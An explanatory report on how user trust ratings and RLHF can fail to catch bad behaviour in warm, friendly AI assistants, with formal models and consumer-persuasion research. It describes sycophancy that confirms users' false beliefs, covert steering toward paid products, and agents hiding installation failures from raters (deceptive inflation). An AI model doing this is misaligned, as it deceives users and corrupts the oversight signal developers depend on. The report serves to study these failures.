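# User trust ratings as a check on warm, rapport-building AI models

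## What trust ratings are and how developers use them

A trust rating is any score a user gives to show how much they trust, like or approve of an AI model or one of its answers. Companies that build chat assistants collect many of these scores and use them to train new models and decide which ones to release. The scores are useful only to the extent that they reflect what a model does. A friendly manner could make them less reliable, because people may rate a pleasant assistant highly and fail to notice that its advice was bad.

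A person who suspects that their colleagues are plotting against them might ask an assistant what it thinks. The assistant kindly replies that they are not imagining things and treats a few coincidences as proof. The person sends a colleague an angry message, then comes back to thank the assistant and clicks thumbs-up. This case is a composite, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found each part of it in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In a random sample, roughly one conversation in two thousand had signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users thanked Claude and acted on the belief. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with such signs received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would see satisfied users and miss the problem.

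### How users' judgments reach developers

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer are the most familiar way to collect user feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can't tell from a binary vote which part of the answer the user was reacting to. Votes are also scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports votes on about 200 of some 36,000 turns over nine weeks of conversations with Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of satisfaction in what people typed next, such as thanks for a repaired build error.

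In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies pay annotators to do this, and the public leaderboard LMArena lets anybody vote. Surge AI, which sells human rating data and so has an interest in criticizing free votes, describes an LMArena voter who preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has little more than half the area. Surge AI attributes the vote to the answer's confident tone, so a wrong answer can win on style without being friendly.

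An A/B test gives a new model to one random group of users and the old model to another, then compares the groups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests for the AI characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for seven days, usually with a tenth of the traffic on each model, and measured how many people used the characters and how much they used them. Usage is behaviour rather than stated opinion, but A/B tests often also compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and stated preferences.

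Surveys can include direct questions about trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had participants judge how respectful and trustworthy an assistant was and how satisfied they were with the conversation. The wording of such questions matters. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) scored perceived trustworthiness using participants' agreement that the advisor had consistently given its best answer, which users can seldom know. Users also often lack the expertise to judge an answer. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), who did not know the source of each answer, rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfying as doctors' answers.

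Developers use these judgments as a reward during training, as a test before release, and as a warning that a model is behaving badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days for flattering users, describes thumbs data as part of the training reward, part of a small A/B test before launch, and something staff watched after launch. Pairwise comparisons supply most of the reward in the method described below, and they also work as a release test. Before public launch, Meta had annotators compare each new version with the previous one. Usage figures and survey answers fit more naturally into release decisions and monitoring. They are harder to train on directly because they arrive late and cover whole conversations or weeks of use, but a developer can train a model to predict them and use the predictions as a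 reward.

Developers can use trust ratings as an oversight signal, which is a measurement used to detect and correct bad behaviour, but only for behaviour that users are able to see. A user who clicks thumbs-down has usually noticed a problem, but a thumbs-up may mean either that there was no problem or that the user missed it.

### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of turning people's judgments into changes in a model. In outline it goes like this:

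1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection, and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices. It gives every answer a score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely it makes a human choice for the higher one.
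4. The assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters. It applies the raters' preferences, including ones they were unaware of, to prompts they never saw. If raters tended to pick the answer with more emojis, the reward model can learn to give such answers higher scores. Meta tried to prevent this by filtering its comparisons for differences in length and emoji count.

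The reward model also becomes an unreliable stand-in when training optimizes too hard for its scores. It scored the twelfth version of Meta's characters higher than the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, a win rate well above the usual range. But in the A/B test, the measure of how heavily people used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

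Meta also built models to predict users' thumbs ratings but decided against using them as a direct reward. Users often skipped the thumbs-up button when a character asked a useful clarifying question and clicked it only on the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored wordy answers higher than questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor gave higher scores to flattery. Meta instead used the thumbs-up predictor to help select example answers for further training.

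User ratings are one of several inputs to training, and at some companies not the main one. OpenAI says its rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its comparable document a constitution. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often generate training data from such documents, though human feedback remains central.

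Developers also use language models to do some of the judging. A model can compare two answers, sometimes against written principles, and developers can use its verdict in training as they would a person's. This avoids relying on human raters who may be tired or charmed, but AI judges can miss errors too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them, with or without a note from a simulated user about the error. In cases where only the revision with the note removed the error, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time when the stronger of two models had done the revising, and 81% of the time when the weaker one had. Users who notice and describe a mistake therefore give developers information that an AI judge may not supply and that a thumbs-up alone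 does not contain.

A model's style can also become friendlier without any rating rewarding it. Meta once removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the model imitating the style of the conversation history.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

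People often use "trust" to mean several things that this report separates. Trust is the user's attitude toward the model. Trustworthiness is whether the model is accurate and honest and acts in the user's interest. Reliance is a behavior of the user, which *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) defines as following the AI's advice in a decision. Following earlier work on automation, the paper treats trust as the attitude that connects a person's beliefs about a system to their intention to rely on it.

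The three do not always move together. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers had told the adviser to argue for assigned answers as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In one experiment, nobody told the students whether their adviser had been right. On the last question, which they had felt unsure about, the adviser that had always been right persuaded students 90% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 89% of the time.

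Afterwards, the students rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect on a seven-point scale. They gave the always-wrong adviser 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, so they had some suspicion but followed the wrong advice anyway. In another experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and the gap in reliance widened to 95% for the always-right adviser and 61% for the always-wrong one. This is a severe test because the adviser was instructed to win the argument, unlike most chatbots. But it shows that developers cannot infer how much users rely on a chatbot from a survey, or infer whether the chatbot is trustworthy from either survey answers or reliance.

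The mismatch can also go in the opposite direction. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that participants preferred AI advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their incentivised behaviour. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more than others did but did not trust it more.

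### Warmth, competence and sycophancy

The social psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick proposed that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly, sincere and well-intentioned someone seems, and competence is how able they seem to carry out their intentions. Researchers have since applied both dimensions to machines, and Yazan and colleagues cite work in which perceived warmth influences trust in AI more than perceived competence does.

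In this scheme, a warm manner is evidence about motives. Among people, that inference is reasonable but fallible, since it takes effort to keep up a show of kindness towards someone you mean to cheat. A chatbot's manner can be changed with an instruction. Yazan and colleagues made an assistant warm by telling it to open with a greeting that praised the question and to add emojis, while its arguments and aims stayed the same as in the neutral version.

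Warmth here means a friendly, caring or praising manner. It differs from sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The two often occur together. In the composite case above, the kind tone was warmth, and the confirmation of the plot was sycophancy. But either can occur without the other. A warm assistant can acknowledge the work a writer put into a chapter and still recommend cutting it, and a curt assistant can answer "Correct" to a false statement. The boundary is less clear for praise, because "great question" doesn't make an answer less accurate, while calling a bad business plan great may cost the user their savings. An experiment that changes tone and agreement together cannot show which one affected the ratings.

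### Four claims that need separate tests

The worry about warm models and trust ratings combines four claims:

- Warmth raises trust ratings.
- Warmth makes errors and steering harder to notice, where steering means pushing a user towards a belief or choice that serves some aim other than the user's own.
- Warm models behave worse than neutral ones, for instance by making more mistakes or agreeing too readily.
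- Training on ratings strengthens all of these effects.

Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false. To test whether warmth raises ratings, researchers can keep the content of the answers fixed, vary the tone and compare the scores. If warmth does raise ratings, that isn't necessarily a problem, since people may simply enjoy a pleasant assistant that is also right. It would still distort comparisons between a warm model and a cool one, because the warm model would get a higher score for its tone. Among equally warm models, bad behaviour would still lower the score.

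If warmth makes errors harder for users to notice, trust ratings stop reflecting those errors, and even comparing the ratings of two equally warm models reveals little about which is more accurate. To test for this, researchers need to plant errors or give the model hidden aims, then measure whether users catch them. Early evidence is mixed. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) agreed more with wrong answers from a warm chatbot than with wrong answers from a less warm one, but Yazan and colleagues found that greetings, praise and emojis on their own made their assistant less persuasive.

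Researchers can test whether warm models behave worse without involving users, by asking a warm and a neutral version the same questions and counting each one's mistakes. If the warm version makes more mistakes and users notice, its trust ratings will drop, and the ratings will have worked as a check on the model.

Testing the claim about training requires an experiment that trains a model on ratings and measures what changes. Raters may reward length or a confident tone, as in the vote on the cake pans, in which case training would strengthen those traits and leave warmth unchanged. Or training might make models warmer but no less accurate, if the other rewards used in training are strong enough to maintain accuracy.

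## The formal argument that warmth can make bad behaviour pay

A warm tone that hides steering could make ratings less informative. It could also lead RLHF to train a model to steer more, because under certain conditions a model that steers its users gets higher ratings than an honest one. The argument starts from the equation developers use to turn people's choices into rewards.

### The Bradley-Terry model

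Reward models usually build on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Every answer has a reward, and the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on d, the reward of a minus the reward of b:

chance of preferring a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, an answer with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88%. Nobody can observe the rewards directly, so developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

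Because only differences in reward count, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading a reward model's scores as absolute measurements. If both answers in a comparison contain the same bad advice, the rater's choice between them provides no information about the advice.

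The formula also has no place for the reason behind a choice, so a flaw that the rater overlooked costs an answer nothing.

### A bonus for tone and a lost penalty

In terms of rewards, a liking for warm answers adds a flat bonus, while a lower chance of noticing steering removes a penalty.

Some evidence suggests that reward models give positive language a flat bonus. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score single-word answers to a request for the greatest thing ever, and words with positive sentiment scored higher. The evidence is weak because the request invites positive words.

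Developers can estimate a flat bonus for warmth and subtract it from ratings. Arena, which runs the LMArena leaderboard, adds style features such as length to its Bradley-Terry regression to separate the effect of style on votes from that of substance. Its *sentiment control* does the same for positive tone, though positive tone may be correlated with answer quality, in which case the correction could also remove credit that an answer deserved. But no such correction can restore a missing penalty for steering that raters never noticed, because the steering didn't lower their votes.

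An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Users rate their satisfaction with a chat on a five-point scale. An honest model with a neutral tone averages 4.0, and a warm tone adds 0.3. Two other models, one neutral and one warm, steer users in 20% of chats, for instance by recommending a product because its maker pays for the placement. The rating rises by 0.5 when the user misses the steering, because the confident recommendation pleases them, and falls by 2 when the user notices.

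Suppose users notice half of the steering when the tone is neutral. A chat with steering then changes the rating by an average of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75. One chat in five contains steering, so the model's average rating falls by 0.15. If users notice only a tenth of the steering when the tone is warm, the average change per steered chat becomes 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.25, and the model's average rating rises by 0.05.

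| Average satisfaction (invented) | Honest model | Model that steers in 20% of chats |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Warm tone | 4.30 | 4.35 |

The ratings rank the neutral models correctly but reverse the order of the warm ones. The 0.3 bonus doesn't cause this reversal, because both warm models get it. If warmth brought the bonus but users still noticed half of the steering, the warm steering model would score 4.15. It would wrongly rank above the neutral honest model, but it would rank below the warm honest one, so training that could change both tone and steering would produce a warm, honest model.

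The general condition follows from the same arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a user notices steering, g the gain in rating when they don't, and c the cost when they do. Steering raises the average rating when (1 − p) × g is greater than p × c, which is the same as

p < g / (g + c)

With g = 0.5 and c = 2, the threshold is 0.2. How often the model steers affects how far the average moves but not in which direction. Even above the threshold, ratings are a weaker check when p is lower. At p = 0.3 the honest model still rates higher, but by 0.05 instead of 0.15, and a developer would need about nine times as many ratings to detect the gap.

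Pairwise comparisons raise the threshold a little, because a rater who notices the steering can only vote against the answer once, however annoyed they are. If we treat the rating points above as Bradley-Terry rewards, a warm answer that steers beats a warm honest one in 62% of comparisons when the rater misses the steering and 12% when the rater notices it. The steering answer therefore wins more than half of all comparisons whenever p, the chance that the rater notices, is below about 0.24.

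Experiments can test whether real values of p are that low. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, asked shoppers which products they thought a chatbot was promoting.

### Why more ratings don't help

Individual ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the user's mood or a misclick. If these errors push scores up as often as down, they are noise, and averaging reduces them. With a hundred times as many ratings, the noise in the average is ten times smaller. An error that always pushes scores in the same direction is bias, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it.

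Suppose individual ratings in the example have a standard deviation of one point. With 100 ratings for each warm model, the steering model comes out ahead about 64% of the time, so the developer has a fair chance of choosing the honest one by luck. With 10,000 ratings each, the steering model comes out ahead almost every time, so the extra data makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

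Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine the hypothesis that annotators under psychological strain come to prefer comforting answers, and trace this shared bias through the whole of RLHF. Their numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any error that raters share. If a fifth of the judgments come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher.

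Training can then amplify the effect. Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of that penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a shift of only three points in the judgments would move a model from giving the comforting answer half the time to giving it 77% of the time.

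Shared errors are also hard to detect by checking whether annotators agree, because people who make the same mistake agree. They make a dataset look more informative than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't change its bias.

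More general theoretical work also finds limits to what extra data can do. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a channel with limited capacity and derives a minimum error that does not depend on dataset size. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is systematically biased on a certain fraction of prompts. If those prompts are known, a training procedure can concentrate its questions on them and reduce the error to a chosen level. For warm models, though, developers would already need to know where the steering occurs, which is what they wanted to learn from the ratings.

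### Raters who see only part of what happened

The example above assumed a chance of noticing, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives the incentive from what raters can see and what they believe about the rest. In its model, an AI agent does a task and the rater sees only some of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what the agent did, estimates how good the result is on average given that belief, and chooses between two logs by the Bradley-Terry rule. Training then treats the choice as if the rater had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, RLHF with unlimited data selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

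They measure the gap with two quantities. Overestimation error is how much better than the truth the results look, and underestimation error is how much worse, each averaged over everything the agent does. Compared with an agent that behaves in the truly best way, an agent can go wrong through:

- **Deceptive inflation:** it increases the rater's overestimation error and looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** it reduces the rater's underestimation error, but the results are truly worse.

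Whenever RLHF selects an agent that is not truly the best, that agent must show at least one of these failures. How good an agent looks, minus how good it is, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The selected agent looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected agent. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error than the best agent, a lower underestimation error, or both.

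In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. The CUDA installation may fail, and the agent can suppress the error messages. A rater who sees a log that mentions only the driver can't tell whether the agent stopped there or failed at CUDA and hid the failure. A hidden failure looks 5 points better than an openly reported one if the rater believes the agent stopped, and r points worse if the rater believes it hid the error, where r is the penalty for hiding. Hiding therefore looks better overall when the rater puts the probability that the agent hid a failure below 5/(5 + r). This threshold has the same form as g/(g + c), but uses the rater's belief about every ambiguous log instead of the share of cases that users catch. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on choices by simulated raters,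 the agents switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, the agent should install NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and a successful installation adds nothing to the log. If the rater assumes that a log with no output means the agent did nothing, RLHF teaches the agent to print a long log as proof, even though the rater would rather not have it. A comparable chatbot would be honest but pad its answers with evidence of its honesty.

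The gap between how good the agent's behaviour looks and how good it is closes if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. If such a rater knew that a model steered in a fifth of its chats, they could mark every chat down by the right amount, and the average would be correct even if they couldn't tell which chats were steered. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that perfect reasoning alone is not enough. It models a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability but assumes the chatbot is impartial. If the chatbot sometimes answers so as to agree, this user can become steadily more confident of something false.

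Developers might instead correct for what raters believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Developers who knew what the evaluators believed could have interpreted the approval as a reward for grasping. With a warm assistant, they would need to estimate how much its tone changes what users believe about its advice. Even with a perfect estimate, they may be unable to determine the right reward. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers cannot learn how much a rater minds the suppression from the rater's choices between logs.

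Lang and colleagues do not include warmth in their proofs. They assume that the rater's judgment does not change with mood or anything similar, and that the agent's words cannot directly shape what the rater observes. They prove that an agent benefits from hiding bad behaviour when the rater's suspicion is low. Whether warmth lowers suspicion is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

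### How training amplifies a tilt in the reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a biased reward makes a model's behaviour more biased. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but their main theorem holds for any property of an answer, so it also covers steering. In idealized form, RLHF reweights the original model's possible answers, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. A property becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with this weight among the original model's answers. If training optimizes only lightly for reward, agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

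The size of the change also depends on how often the original model agrees with the false belief. If it almost never does, training has very little to amplify. Strong optimization can increase agreement even when agreeing answers earn a lower average reward, because a few with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. In the simplest case, light training makes the model agree more only if the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. As another invented example, suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 10% of the time in the remaining pair. The log-odds are +0.2 in the nine pairs and −2.2 in the other, so the average is slightly negative and light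 training makes the model agree less. Occasional strong disapproval can therefore outweigh a widespread mild liking for agreement. But strong disapproval mostly comes from raters who have noticed that something is wrong, and a disarming tone would keep them from noticing.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes towards a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy became more frequent on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less frequent on the others, which were the majority.

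They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. If so, thumbs votes would be riskier than independent annotators' choices. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough that training doesn't increase such agreement. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a similar penalty for steering would require one for steering.

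### When the argument fails

Praise and emojis may make users suspicious of the assistant, in which case they will notice more steering, not less. If they noticed 70% of it in the example, the warm steering model would average 4.05 against 4.3 for the warm honest one, and ratings would be a better check on warm models than on neutral ones. Yazan and colleagues found that greetings, praise and emojis made an assistant less persuasive, which is consistent with this. However, users can also suspect honest warm models, which may then learn to put effort into looking honest, like the agent with the long log.

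Warmth may also go together with good conduct. If warm models steered in 5% of chats and neutral ones in 20%, a developer who chose the warm model for its ratings would get the better-behaved one. In a parallel case, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people's preference for answers that validate the user was often strongest where the user was right. The study used a language model to grade how far answers in three collections of human choices validated the user, then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less validating from the share in which it was more validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic), 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most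 common result in all three.

This weakens the idea that raters simply reward flattery, but the results vary between datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of validation in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that training on warm text does not always make a model less accurate.

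Even if warm models behave well on average, one that steers users slightly more will score slightly higher as long as users miss enough of the steering. Further training can then erode the good conduct that justified the high ratings.

The argument also fails if raters learn the outcome before they rate. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method based on this idea. If raters later discovered all of the steering in the example, the warm steering model would average 3.9 and lose clearly to the honest one. But learning the outcome helps only if it reveals what the model did. A customer who is happy with the product an assistant steered them towards may never find out that a cheaper one would have done just as well.

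## Consumer research on when people notice persuasion

In the formal argument, steering raises a model's ratings when too few users notice it. Consumer researchers have spent three decades studying what makes people notice a similar kind of influence, mostly in shops and advertisements. Almost every adult knows that a pleasant sales clerk who praises a customer's taste may also be trying to close a sale. But the experiments suggest that people often don't think of this when it would help them, and at other times suspect clerks who have nothing left to gain.

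### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Friestad and Wright (1994) objected in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Their model describes an agent, who tries to persuade, and a target, who tries to reach their own goals. Someone buying a used car, for example, knows something about cars (topic knowledge), about this dealer and dealers in general (agent knowledge), and about how sellers persuade (persuasion knowledge). Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about sellers' motives and tactics, whether those tactics work or are fair, and how to respond to them.

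Suppose a car dealer mentions that another buyer is coming at four o'clock. A customer who takes this as information may hurry, while one who recognizes it as a sales tactic may ask what the other buyer offered, or go home and think. Friestad and Wright call this shift a *change of meaning*, in which the customer starts responding to the motive behind the remark. The customer can still use the dealer's help to find a suitable car while discounting the dealer's compliments. Someone who wrongly sees a trick will also act on that belief.

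People who ask an assistant for advice often have little topic knowledge. They may have even less agent knowledge, since few users know what a company trained or instructed its model to do. They have learned about persuasion largely from dealing with sellers, and they may not think to apply those lessons to a chatbot that isn't visibly selling anything.

### Flattery before and after the sale

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested when people apply what they know about persuasion. They start from the idea that we automatically form a first impression of someone, such as that a salesperson is nice, and may then correct it if we consider that the salesperson would be nice anyway to make a sale. The correction takes effort, so it can fail if the motive doesn't come to mind or if the person is attending to something else.

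The experiments varied how obvious a salesperson's ulterior motive was and how busy the person judging the salesperson was. The salesperson flattered a customer either before the purchase, when the compliment could still help the sale, or after it, when an ulterior motive was less obvious. Participants took the role of either the customer or an observer and judged the salesperson. Campbell and Kirmani treated customers as busy because they have to keep up a conversation and make a decision, while an observer only has to watch.

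When the flattery came before the purchase, customers and observers both used their persuasion knowledge and rated the salesperson as less sincere. When it came afterwards, customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, suspicious thoughts and guesses about the salesperson's intent accounted for the differences in rated sincerity. Prompting busy customers to think about ulterior motives beforehand, in a context unrelated to the shop, made them more suspicious. Prompting people to think about unrelated ideas could stop even observers from becoming suspicious. Only thoughts about motives reliably changed the judgment, while thinking about sales tactics in general had little effect.

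If the same holds for chatbots, the user is in the customer's position, busy reading, typing and worrying about their own problem while judging the assistant. A paid annotator who compares two finished answers is closer to an observer and might notice steering that a user would miss. Warmth could make a motive harder to think of in either setting, though Campbell and Kirmani varied the timing of flattery, not the salesperson's warmth.

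Another possible explanation for the gap between customers and observers is that observers may resent seeing somebody else get a compliment. NTU's *Flattery will get you everything*, an account of research on overheard flattery in shops, reports that observers felt envy and reacted badly to the salesperson, but only when they had to answer quickly. With time to think, they tended to judge the salesperson favourably. Envy also wouldn't explain why customers became more suspicious when they thought about motives beforehand.

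A harder problem is that the observers may have been wrong. If a compliment after the sale was sincere, the trusting customer judged it better than the suspicious observer did. The ratings measure suspicion, and the study has no measure of actual sincerity to compare them with.

### Questions that nobody takes for persuasion

Asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it, which researchers call the *mere-measurement effect*. Hardly anybody recognizes such questions as a persuasion tactic, whereas flattery is a familiar one. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) studied these questions in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*. They describe an earlier experiment in which 4% of people agreed to volunteer three hours for a cancer charity when asked directly, compared with 31% of people who had first predicted whether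 they would volunteer and were asked later.

Williams and colleagues suspected that survey questions can influence people's behavior because they don't look like persuasion. They asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty foods, in the coming week. Some students saw only the question. Others also saw a sponsor's name below it, either a fairly neutral body such as the American Dental Association or an invented one with an obvious interest, such as the "Association of Dental Products Manufacturers". A week later, the students reported what they had done. In the second experiment, half of the students also had to count their eye blinks while reading and answering, which used up some of their attention.

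| Average times in the following week | No question | Question alone | Neutral sponsor | Interested sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flossing, full attention | 2.66 | 5.27 | 5.33 | 1.92 |
| Flossing, counting blinks | 2.70 | 6.25 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Fatty food, full attention | 6.88 | 3.78 | 3.27 | 7.13 |
| Fatty food, counting blinks | 6.96 | 4.18 | 3.80 | 4.06 |

Just asking the question roughly doubled flossing and nearly halved consumption of fatty food. The effect disappeared when the question came from manufacturers with an interest in the outcome, but only among students who weren't distracted. Students who were counting blinks responded to the manufacturers' question much as they would have to one from no particular source.

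In a small pretest for the third experiment, 79% of the blink counters could pick the sponsor's name from a list, compared with 86% of the others. Most of them therefore had the information that should have made them suspicious, but they didn't use it. A user who has read that an assistant earns commission on sales could likewise fail to consider it halfway through a long conversation about which laptop to buy.

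The third experiment replaced self-reports with a choice between rice cakes and chocolate chip cookies. Among students with full attention, 83% took cookies if nobody had asked them about fatty food, 37% if they were asked with no sponsor named, and 78% if the question came from an organic growers' association. The last figure fell to 40% among students distracted by counting blinks. Williams and colleagues also timed how quickly students classified words such as "suspicious" and "manipulate" as good or bad. Students with full attention were fastest when they had seen the association named as sponsor, averaging 0.94 seconds against 1.12 when they had seen no sponsor. This suggests that they were already thinking about manipulation. The timing test avoided asking them directly, which might itself have prompted those thoughts.

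In the last experiment, students read a research summary before being asked about joining Teach for America, a volunteer teaching programme. Of those who read about something unrelated, 34% then asked for more information, compared with 13% of those who read about the mere-measurement effect and 11% of students who were never asked the question. Reading a few paragraphs about the tactic removed nearly all of its influence, at least for the next few minutes.

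The weekly counts deserve some caution because students who got no question flossed 6.41 times a week in the first experiment but 2.66 times in the second, a bigger difference than the question made in either. Critics also disputed the statistics in a later study by the same researchers on questions about vices. Fitzsimons, Block and Williams (2007) responded in *Asking questions about vices really does increase vice behavior* with several replications and stood by their conclusion. The cookie experiment is better evidence than the flossing reports because an assistant secretly recorded what people took.

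### Suspicion of harmless praise

Noticing a motive didn't always leave people better off. In the first experiment by Williams and colleagues, students who saw the question sponsored by dental manufacturers resisted the sponsor by flossing less, 1.75 times in the week compared with 6.41 for students who got no question.

Real shoppers can be too suspicious as well. Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke had clerks at a sunglasses kiosk flatter customers before or after they bought, or merely chat with them (Florida State University, 2007). The kiosk was in a student union building, and UBC News reports that the participants were 102 university students. In the field experiments for her thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main (2004) found that shoppers paid little attention to when the flattery came. They reacted badly to it even after they had paid, when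 the clerk had much less reason to flatter them. Criticizing the customer first, which might have made the later praise more believable, improved the response only slightly. Main calls this excessive suspicion the *sinister attribution error*.

These results are hard to reconcile with the trusting customers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments. One possible reason is that people using a sales kiosk are always aware of the selling motive. If so, praise from an assistant inside a shopping site should arouse more suspicion than the same praise from a general assistant. Yazan and colleagues' finding that praise and emojis made an assistant less persuasive would then be unsurprising in a setting where users expect a sales pitch.

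False suspicion also changes the arithmetic of ratings. In the earlier invented example, where missed steering gains g = 0.5 points and noticed steering costs c = 2, the threshold for noticing was 20%. Suppose users also suspect honest chats by mistake, with probability q, and take off the same 2 points. Steering now pays whenever the chance of noticing it, p, satisfies

p < (g + qc) / (g + c) = 0.2 + 0.8q

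If users wrongly suspect a quarter of honest chats, they must catch more than 40% of the steering before the honest model gets higher ratings. A warm manner that made users suspicious of everything could therefore leave ratings no better as a check. For ratings to improve, it would have to raise suspicion more in chats with steering than in honest ones.

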